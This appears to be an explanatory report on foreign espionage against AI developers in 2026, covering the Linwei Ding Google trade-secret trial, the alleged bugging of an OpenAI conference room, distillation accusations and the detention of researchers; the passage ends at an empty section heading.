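# Foreign intelligence services and AI developers: espionage, detained researchers and prisoner swaps

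## What intelligence services want from AI developers

Intelligence services, which collect secret information abroad or work against foreign spies at home, have long targeted armies, ministries and arms makers. They now also target companies that build advanced AI systems, because a state that obtains a rival's research can close a technical gap without doing the years of work behind it. Most of the known attempts look like ordinary espionage, in which an employee copies files or an intruder gets into the network. But some of what an AI developer knows exists only in the heads of its staff, and states can try to get it by the cruder method of detaining them.

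As of December 2026, no publicly documented prisoner swap has involved a researcher from a leading AI lab. Most evidence on how states use detained scientists comes from other sciences, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

Some of this is economic espionage under US law, which means stealing trade secrets with the intent or knowledge that a foreign state will benefit. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison for it, compared with 10 for stealing the same secrets without that link to a foreign state. If prosecutors can prove the copying but not the link, they can bring only the lesser charge, even when the case involves a lab's most valuable files and a competitor abroad.

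### Four things worth taking

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it to drop its refusals. A file of a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a thief can take it without help from anyone who understands the model. This is why security planners worry about weights so much. RAND, a US research organisation, has a five-level scale for protecting them, which runs from amateur attackers up to the top operations of the most capable states. Stolen weights give the thief one model but very little information about how to build the next. One model may be enough for China, which Mahmood (2026) called a "fast-following adversary" in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

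Only some of an AI developer's research know-how is stored in files. Source code, experiment logs and internal write-ups are as easy to copy as model weights and much smaller, so they are easier to get past a system that watches for large transfers. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down or steal as a file. An engineer who has kept a large training run going through its failures knows which warning signs matter and which plausible ideas wasted three months. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded using written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. If AI research is similar, a state with all the documents may still need people who have done the work.

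Access to a lab's systems means a working way in, such as an employee's account or a hidden program on a server. A password is easy to copy but stops working once the lab changes it. While access lasts, an intelligence service can read new work as it appears, and use or tamper with unreleased models. Hackers can sometimes get in without help, but it is often quicker to have somebody inside.

Intelligence services want to know what a lab plans to build and when, and which employees are in debt, unhappy, or have family within a foreign state's reach. Some of this is in calendars and personnel files that a thief could copy. If executives decide something in a meeting and write nothing down, a service can learn of it only from someone who was present or from a microphone. Details about staff also help a service decide whom to approach next.

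### The routes

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, whether willingly, under pressure or through deception. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

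Surveillance and personal approaches don't require an agent employed at the company. A service can follow employees, bug a room, or send someone to befriend or court a person who knows things. An applicant may also get a job under an invented or borrowed name. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

Hackers steal files or gain access remotely, usually from a country that will not extradite them, but a state can detain a researcher only if they travel to its territory. It can then arrest them or impose an exit ban, an order that stops a person from leaving the country, whether or not they have been charged with a crime.

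Services mix these methods. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China in June 2026 that China's campaign "blends cyber espionage, human intelligence, academic collaboration, and commercial investments" (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Joint research and investment are legal in themselves, which makes it easy to suspect far too many people. John Yang, head of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and some witnesses and lawmakers argued that broad suspicion of students and researchers of Chinese descent undermines US security. One practical reason to agree with them is that a researcher who leaves under suspicion can lawfully take their tacit knowledge to their next employer.

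### Getting it without spies

Much of what a foreign developer wants is public. Labs and universities publish papers, and some companies release their model weights. Hiring probably transfers tacit knowledge better than theft does. An engineer who changes employers may use their general skill and experience but not the old employer's files or trade secrets, and lawyers often dispute the line between the two.

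Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is more disputed. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, stores the answers and any reasoning the model displays, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers covertly distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

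In September 2026 three US agencies accused China-based AI companies of doing that to leading American models. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes them describing the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) puts the word "attack" in quotation marks when explaining the method, which seems about right, since nobody has to break into anything and the weights never leave the lab.

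The White House had made a similar accusation in April, in a memo covered in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. White House officials alleged extraction on an industrial scale but conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals. That shortfall leaves a reason to steal model weights as well. Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers for customers, welcomed the memo and called such attacks "a serious national security threat". The September accusation names companies, but a claim that an intelligence service directed any of them would need separate evidence.

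### What a state can do with a detained researcher

The most visible use of a detainee is in a prisoner swap, in which two or more states release people they hold in return for each other. A state that wants its own agents back therefore has a reason to hold foreigners whom another government will trade for. The more the home government wants a prisoner returned, the more the detaining state can demand, and press coverage tends to strengthen its position. The United States has an official label, wrongful detention, for a citizen held abroad without just cause, often as leverage. The detaining state usually rejects the label and points to its own courts.

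Questioning a detainee requires no counterpart abroad. Interrogators have weeks or months, can return to the same point many times, and can check the answers against material they already hold. In a documented case from outside AI, Chinese officials questioned the seismologist Youlin Chen in detention. For an AI lab, questioning is the route that most directly targets tacit knowledge. An engineer might caution against overrating it, because know-how that takes a team and a computing cluster to demonstrate is hard to convey in an interrogation room, and a frightened prisoner may say whatever ends the session. The home country can later recover some information through debriefing, the structured questioning of a released or returning person about what they saw, said and learned. Debriefing can also establish what the captor asked, which is a fair guide to what the captor did not yet know.

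Intelligence services also try to recruit detained researchers, offering release, dropped charges or safety for relatives in exchange for later reports. This works only if the researcher returns to their old job and nobody there suspects anything.

One detention can serve all three purposes. Officials might question a researcher in the first weeks, propose cooperation once they know what the researcher has access to, and hold the researcher for a swap if the answer is no. The purposes also conflict. Publicity raises a prisoner's value in a trade but makes them useless as a secret agent, so a captor who hopes to recruit someone has a reason to keep the case quiet, and perhaps to ask the family to do the same.

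Outsiders can seldom prove which purpose came first. The arresting state files ordinary charges, often in a closed court, and has no reason to admit another motive. The prisoner knows what the interrogators asked but not why somebody ordered the arrest. Even a swap does not settle the question, because a state may arrest a person on real suspicion and only later realize it can trade them.

### What officials said in 2026

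Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July that if you work for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said US counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", in part because counterterrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking China. All the witnesses that day were former officials, and Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) gives no figures from them on thefts from AI labs. The firmest precedents in the article are earlier cases in which US officials assessed that China had stolen data on military aircraft. The testimony, which came with a request for more resources, is therefore plausible, informed opinion about what a capable service would want.

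In a CNBC interview on 16 October, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and urged companies to stay vigilant, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). He was responding to the arrest of a former OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room that an executive used. Clayton said the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with the American lead in AI, but prosecutors have charged the man with unlawful interception of conversations, not espionage. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) drew a narrower lesson, that AI companies need tighter control over what employees can access, which holds regardless of who the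 recording was for.

The NSA went furthest, saying on 8 December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people". It gave no cases or numbers in the statement, which was made to Lotz (2026) for *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency was also answering criticism. Reuters had reported that it was considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a first look at any significant code-breaking results, and that labs had paused such research under NSA pressure. The agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow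 the work. An agency that wants more say over the labs has a motive to stress the threat to them, but it also sees more of that threat than anyone outside, so the public cannot tell how far that motive shapes its warning.

There is little public data on successful thefts, and nobody publishes a total. Victims may not know they were robbed, companies that do know may keep quiet to avoid worrying investors, and agencies classify what they learn. Some figures exist for attempts. Nextgov reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. In October a White House task force on AI was still due to review and develop ways for labs to notify the government of breaches and hacks, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

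Instead, the public has a handful of cases. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) lists the OpenAI bugging charge, an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman linked to Chinese intelligence, and the prison sentence of former Google engineer Linwei Ding for stealing AI trade secrets. Only the Google case has produced a conviction, and a court partly overturned it in August.

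### Whose spying gets into the record

All states that can spy do so, including the United States. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. *Der Spiegel* added that the agency had obtained source code for some of Huawei's products. American officials distinguish this from economic espionage, saying they do not pass stolen secrets to American companies.

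The public record consists mostly of cases brought by the United States and its allies, where prosecutors publish indictments and reporters can attend most trials. China tries espionage cases in closed court and releases little information about them. A count of known cases therefore reflects differences in disclosure as much as differences in spying.

Beijing rejects American accusations of systematic theft and describes itself as a victim. The Ministry of State Security regularly warns Chinese citizens that foreign spies are after the country's data and technology. The most telling evidence on AI is a *Wall Street Journal* report from early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal what Chinese labs were doing, or that Washington would detain one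 of them as a bargaining chip.

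## Linwei Ding and the copied Google files

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best documented theft from an AI developer, because prosecutors had to set it out for a jury and a judge then scrutinized their account. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of both stealing trade secrets and economic espionage, but in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. What Ding copied and how he got it out are largely settled, and the long argument was over whether he did it for China.

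### The job and the files

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software platform for Google's supercomputing data centres, including software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI developers train on, run efficiently. Google limited its most sensitive technical documents to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was allowed to open them because his did.

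Prosecutors sorted what Ding took into seven categories, none of which covers model weights. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for itself. They cover the chip's internals, the machines and systems built around it, and the software that spreads work across many TPUs. Two more cover the machines and software Google uses for GPUs, which it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card, which moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

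Ding uploaded files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). Prosecutors claimed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The "more than two thousand pages" in official statements probably refers to those 105 documents.

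### Getting the files out

Ding copied the contents of Google documents into Apple Notes on his work MacBook. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. The Justice Department alleged that this helped him "evade immediate detection" but did not specify which security control failed to detect each step, so some of that has to be inferred.

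Access limits could not stop the copying, since Ding had permission to read the documents. Google also ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs certain transfers into and out of the network. Such systems often recognise a sensitive file by its name, label or digital fingerprint, and text pasted into a note and saved as a PDF may have none of these. Google did log transfers to outside storage, but an upload from a Google laptop to a Google Cloud account probably looked less suspicious than one to an unknown server. Investigators found the first upload in the logs 19 months after it took place.

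If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, a separate Google system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office building while he was in China, so the entry records showed him at work. The scans should have made a location alert more likely, because any log-in from a Chinese address would have conflicted with a badge scan in California. Ding may have stayed off the network on those days, or connected through an address that looked American. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans. The indictment charges only Ding.

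Google first caught Ding over a much smaller upload, which he made from China to a second personal account on 2 December. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted anything confidential. His colleague was scanning Ding's badge that same day. Google apparently believed him, since it did not find the older uploads until three weeks later. In the meantime, he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned.

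Ding was exposed when Google learned, on or about 29 December, that he had pitched his own company, as its chief executive, at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Google cut off his access, locked his laptop, searched his network history and reviewed camera footage from the door. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

### Two offences, one extra element

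Both crimes in the case come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To prove theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a secret, meant somebody other than its owner to profit, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. To prove economic espionage, under section 1831, they must show that the defendant expected the theft to benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", such as a company or institute that a foreign government controls. They don't have to show that he expected it to harm the owner. The maximum fine per count is $250,000 for theft of trade secrets and $5 million for economic espionage.

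Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024, on four counts of theft only (Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). In February 2025 they replaced that indictment with a 14-count one that added espionage, with one count of theft and one of espionage for each category of files.

Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, finding that the text of the law "requires no such government interaction" (Courthouse News). But at an April 2025 hearing he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June he called the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "dubious" (Law360).

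### Did he mean to help China?

There was strong evidence that Ding had a commercial motive. In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan, and an affiliate took a seven percent stake. In a document for a company chat group, Ding cited experience with Google's platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

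Prosecutors had less evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state. In November 2023 he circulated slides citing national policies on AI, including one from the State Council, China's cabinet. The next month he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese government sponsors such programmes, which offer salaries, funding or laboratory space to attract people with research experience abroad. Ding wrote that his product would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A company memo from that month listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers. At trial, prosecutors said he also planned to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips (Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*).

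The slides and the application are weak evidence of loyalty. Founders quote government policy to show investors there is a market, and anyone applying for public money says the public will benefit. The plan to work with state bodies is better evidence of economic espionage, because the law only requires the thief to know that a state body will benefit.

The defence described Ding as an employee who was preparing to leave. According to The Wire China, his lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and prosecutors produced no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. In closing, his attorney Grant Fondo argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used them or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). The lack of any known recipient weakens the espionage case. The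 personal-notes explanation is harder to believe, because he downloaded the files within weeks of swearing he had deleted everything.

### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

In June Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

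The timing of the evidence became a problem for the espionage convictions. Prosecutors had charged thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of links to the state came from the following autumn and winter. At a hearing on the convictions, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022, and that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

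Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August, for reasons that went beyond the dates. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, by late 2023 Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). That phrase may favour the defence a little too much, since a government that paid for a supercomputer would also receive one. The result might have been closer if prosecutors had built the espionage counts around the December download.

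On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentence is light for this kind of crime. According to the Justice Department, another California engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft, though his files described military technology such as sensors for detecting missile launches. Chhabria had called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), which may help explain the difference.

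Ding was appealing his conviction as of October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The five targets were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a related partnership. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department used a 2023 law that targets people who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require proof that a foreign government gained, so Ding's acquittal on espionage did not prevent the sanctions. Beijing expressed strong opposition, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)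 describes the espionage verdict without mentioning that the judge had overturned it two months earlier.

### Serving a state without a handler

Nobody has shown that a Chinese official asked Ding for anything. His case differs in this from that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American jury convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aviation secrets. Ding seems to have chosen the files himself, for a company he hoped would make him rich. But China had made that company more attractive to start, and a government can gain a good deal through such incentives without using agents. The Chinese government had announced that it wanted computing infrastructure, it sponsored programmes for people who brought expertise home, and its agencies and universities were potential customers.

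People who take secrets for personal profit can also be convicted of espionage. Another federal jury found Ji Wang, a fibre laser expert in New York state, guilty of economic espionage for taking defence research that he wanted to use to start a business in China (Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*).

Most engineers who go home to start a company take only their experience. Ding copied files, but the trial produced no evidence that anyone in China had received them, so any benefit to China was still only a possibility. A lab searching for foreign handlers would probably have missed him. His undisclosed job as a chief executive and his year of uploads were better clues, and Google could have investigated both without knowing anything about his loyalties.

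### What the documents are worth without the team

The stolen trade secrets were mostly design documents and specifications. A reader would learn what Google had built and how the parts fitted together, and could avoid some expensive dead ends. They would still have to write the software, get it running on thousands of chips and work out why it kept failing. The laser builders Collins studied faced a similar problem and could not get their lasers working from written sources alone.

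The TPU files are probably the hardest to use, because a Chinese company that wanted to copy the chip would need an advanced factory and high-bandwidth memory, and US export controls restrict China's access to both. The chip designs still had obvious commercial value, since some were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The GPU files would be easier to use, because a company can buy or rent GPUs, and software that keeps a large cluster of them busy is useful whoever made the chips. That software was also the part of the system closest to Ding's own work, and the product Zhisuan proposed to sell.

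Ding could supply some of the missing know-how himself. He told investors that he was one of ten people able to replicate Google's system (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). But founders often exaggerate to investors, and one engineer who had worked on part of the platform was a poor substitute for the teams that built it. The documents would have been worth far more to an established Chinese chip designer with hundreds of experienced engineers who could tell which details mattered.

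The FBI seized Ding's devices and searched both of his accounts by mid-January 2024. It may have recovered every copy of the files, though nobody can prove that, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* may therefore be too pessimistic in concluding that "the material is still gone". The files are also becoming outdated, since Google has released newer generations of TPU.

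### The technology-theft strike force

In February 2023, while Ding was still uploading files, the US Justice and Commerce departments announced the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign adversaries. It focused on export law violations and covered technologies including AI, supercomputing and quantum computing, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement and Prosecution Is Aim of New Strike Force*. By the end of 2024 it had brought charges in 25 criminal cases.

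The Trump administration later disbanded the strike force, according to six people cited in a December 2026 *New York Times* investigation (IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026)). The newspaper wrote that the administration "showed little interest" in the problem. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, which does not explain why it disbanded the strike force.

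Disbanding it did not end prosecutions. The Justice Department took Ding to trial a year into Trump's second term. A likelier effect is weaker coordination between prosecutors and the Commerce officials who investigate illegal exports, which would be hard to see from outside. In July 2026 the department also permanently abandoned a 15-year-old economic espionage prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

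On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's term for AI. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be its main link to a similar White House group. Its stated purpose is to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others, which overlaps only partly with catching engineers who, like Ding, copy files about how to build it.

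## Surveillance, personal approaches and false identities at AI companies in 2026

In October 2026 US prosecutors accused an engineer at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of trying to find out what executives say to each other in a meeting room. Such conversations are often not written down, unlike the documents that Linwei Ding copied at Google, which he was allowed to open. The OpenAI case is the best documented of several incidents that year in which somebody followed, courted or impersonated people who work on AI. The press has called most of them espionage, but the evidence that a foreign state was involved varies widely.

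### The recorder behind the television

The authorities and the company announced the case on 13 October, after a court unsealed the criminal complaint. Reports that month of a spy at OpenAI's office are about the same man. Two days after the announcement, Sexton (2026) treated the spying as a fact in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, although prosecutors had charged the man only with eavesdropping.

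Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta. His online profiles described him as an engineering lead on OpenAI's platform for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that sweeps rooms for bugs found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that Alfozan had no permission to use. Somebody had hidden the recorder in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

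Prosecutors allege that he spent the last week of September using his wife's account to ask a chatbot how to build such a recorder. He wanted it to start when somebody spoke, allow live listening and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting-room calendars and find out where executives met with outside partners.

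OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it could send out data in a way designed to evade monitoring. But Forlini (2026) noted in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that the device in the FBI's photograph carries the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells cheap electronics to hobbyists and engineers. If the allegations are right, whoever built it was still asking a chatbot for instructions days before planting it. A professional intelligence service could have supplied something harder to find, but it might also prefer parts that anyone can buy, because they don't lead back to it. The hardware is therefore only weak evidence that Alfozan acted alone.

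On 5 October, after OpenAI had removed the recorder, a camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI said it had worked with the FBI on when to fire him, so as not to disrupt the investigation. Before firing him, it suspended his network access, kept him out of parts of the office, took his work equipment and placed him on leave. Forlini called the 5 October visit a sign of "a continued breakdown in security", which is fair if OpenAI already suspected him by then. The visit also produced the most useful footage in the case, since the earlier recordings described in the announcement only show him near the room.

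The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. By the time of the announcement, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked.

### A job offer from Riyadh

Prosecutors described Alfozan's Saudi contacts in a memo asking the court to keep him in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, including on the day he looked behind the television. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan replied that he would stay until his stock vested. In May the royal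 wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

Investigators also found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited in mid-September. It listed an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. The family had one-way tickets for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to start. After the arrest his wife and son left without him, on a flight that a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for.

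The messages fit equally well whether Alfozan was collecting secrets for the Saudi state before going home or had a good job waiting in Riyadh and decided for himself to bring something along, much as Ding seems to have chosen files for his own company. The published messages are about hiring him and do not mention recordings. Saudi Arabia recruits AI engineers openly, and a royal who wants to employ one need not be running him as an agent. Alfozan may also have had a private commercial motive. CNBC reported, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026), that he also appears as a partner at Raed Ventures, which invests mainly in Middle Eastern and North African companies. An investor could profit from knowing OpenAI's plans.

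The Saudi government's eagerness to help Alfozan after his arrest is more suspicious, but it had also helped a Saudi defendant whose case had nothing to do with secrets. In 2017 Abdulrahman Noorah, a Saudi student in Oregon, was awaiting trial over a fatal hit-and-run when he cut off his ankle monitor and fled, eventually turning up in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate had paid his $100,000 bail. The consulate's help for Alfozan is therefore poor evidence that he was a spy, but it is a good reason to worry that he might disappear.

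### From jail to house arrest

At a hearing on 19 October, Judge Alex Tse initially found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in a letter to cover bond of any amount. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" Tse asked, and compared the letter to a blank cheque. Alfozan's lawyer replied that his client was a permanent resident who wanted to stay and was weeks away from citizenship, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026). Seeking citizenship could be consistent with the list of tasks for moving to Riyadh, because a permanent resident who works abroad for years may lose the right to return, which a citizen would keep.

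In November another defence lawyer, David Rizk, asked Tse to reconsider. He wrote that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was assuming "without support" that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and allowed Alfozan to go home on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order not to leave Northern California. Alfozan had pleaded not guilty earlier that month, and his trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

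The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his extensive communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. They were due to argue this in court on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

The messages and the flight are evidence of ties to the Saudi government, so The Jerusalem Post went too far in reporting that prosecutors had offered no proof of such ties. But prosecutors have not publicly shown that he made a recording at any Saudi official's request, or that he planned to hand one over.

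Prosecutors don't need to show who received any recording, or how good it was, to convict him under federal wiretap law. The law makes it a crime to use a device to intercept a private conversation, or to try to, with a maximum sentence of five years. Working as an undeclared agent of a foreign government is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. For that charge, prosecutors must prove that the defendant agreed to act under that government's direction or control.

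Prosecutors had such proof in an earlier San Francisco case. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes charges that two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, after prosecutors showed that a Saudi official had given him a luxury watch and at least $200,000. His colleague Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in 2015, before prosecutors had charged him. The case makes the theory about Alfozan more plausible, since Saudi officials have used tech employees in the same city before. It also helps explain why OpenAI let the FBI influence when it would fire Alfozan.

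### Watching staff and courting executives

OpenAI's case involved an employee, but outsiders can also learn a lot about a company by following its staff. Constantin lists a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, among the cases that have put state espionage on Silicon Valley's agenda. An intelligence service that follows employees can learn where they live, whom they meet and what might embarrass them, and use that to plan an approach or to frighten them. But people also stalk for private reasons, so the charge and the suspect's nationality do not by themselves establish that Russia ordered the stalking.

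The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips, had helped Chinese customers get around American export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. Allegations followed in 2026 that a Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has denied in writing that she was a spy, and China has also rejected the allegation.

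A customer has an obvious commercial reason to get close to the head of a company whose chips are scarce, so a close relationship is weak evidence of espionage. If the allegation were true, it could still matter a great deal, because someone the chief executive trusts may hear about supply, customers and talks with governments long before the company's engineers do, and may be able to influence decisions. Access badges and file permissions can't prevent such leaks, because the executive is entitled to know all of this information and decides whom to tell.

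### Borrowing a real person's name

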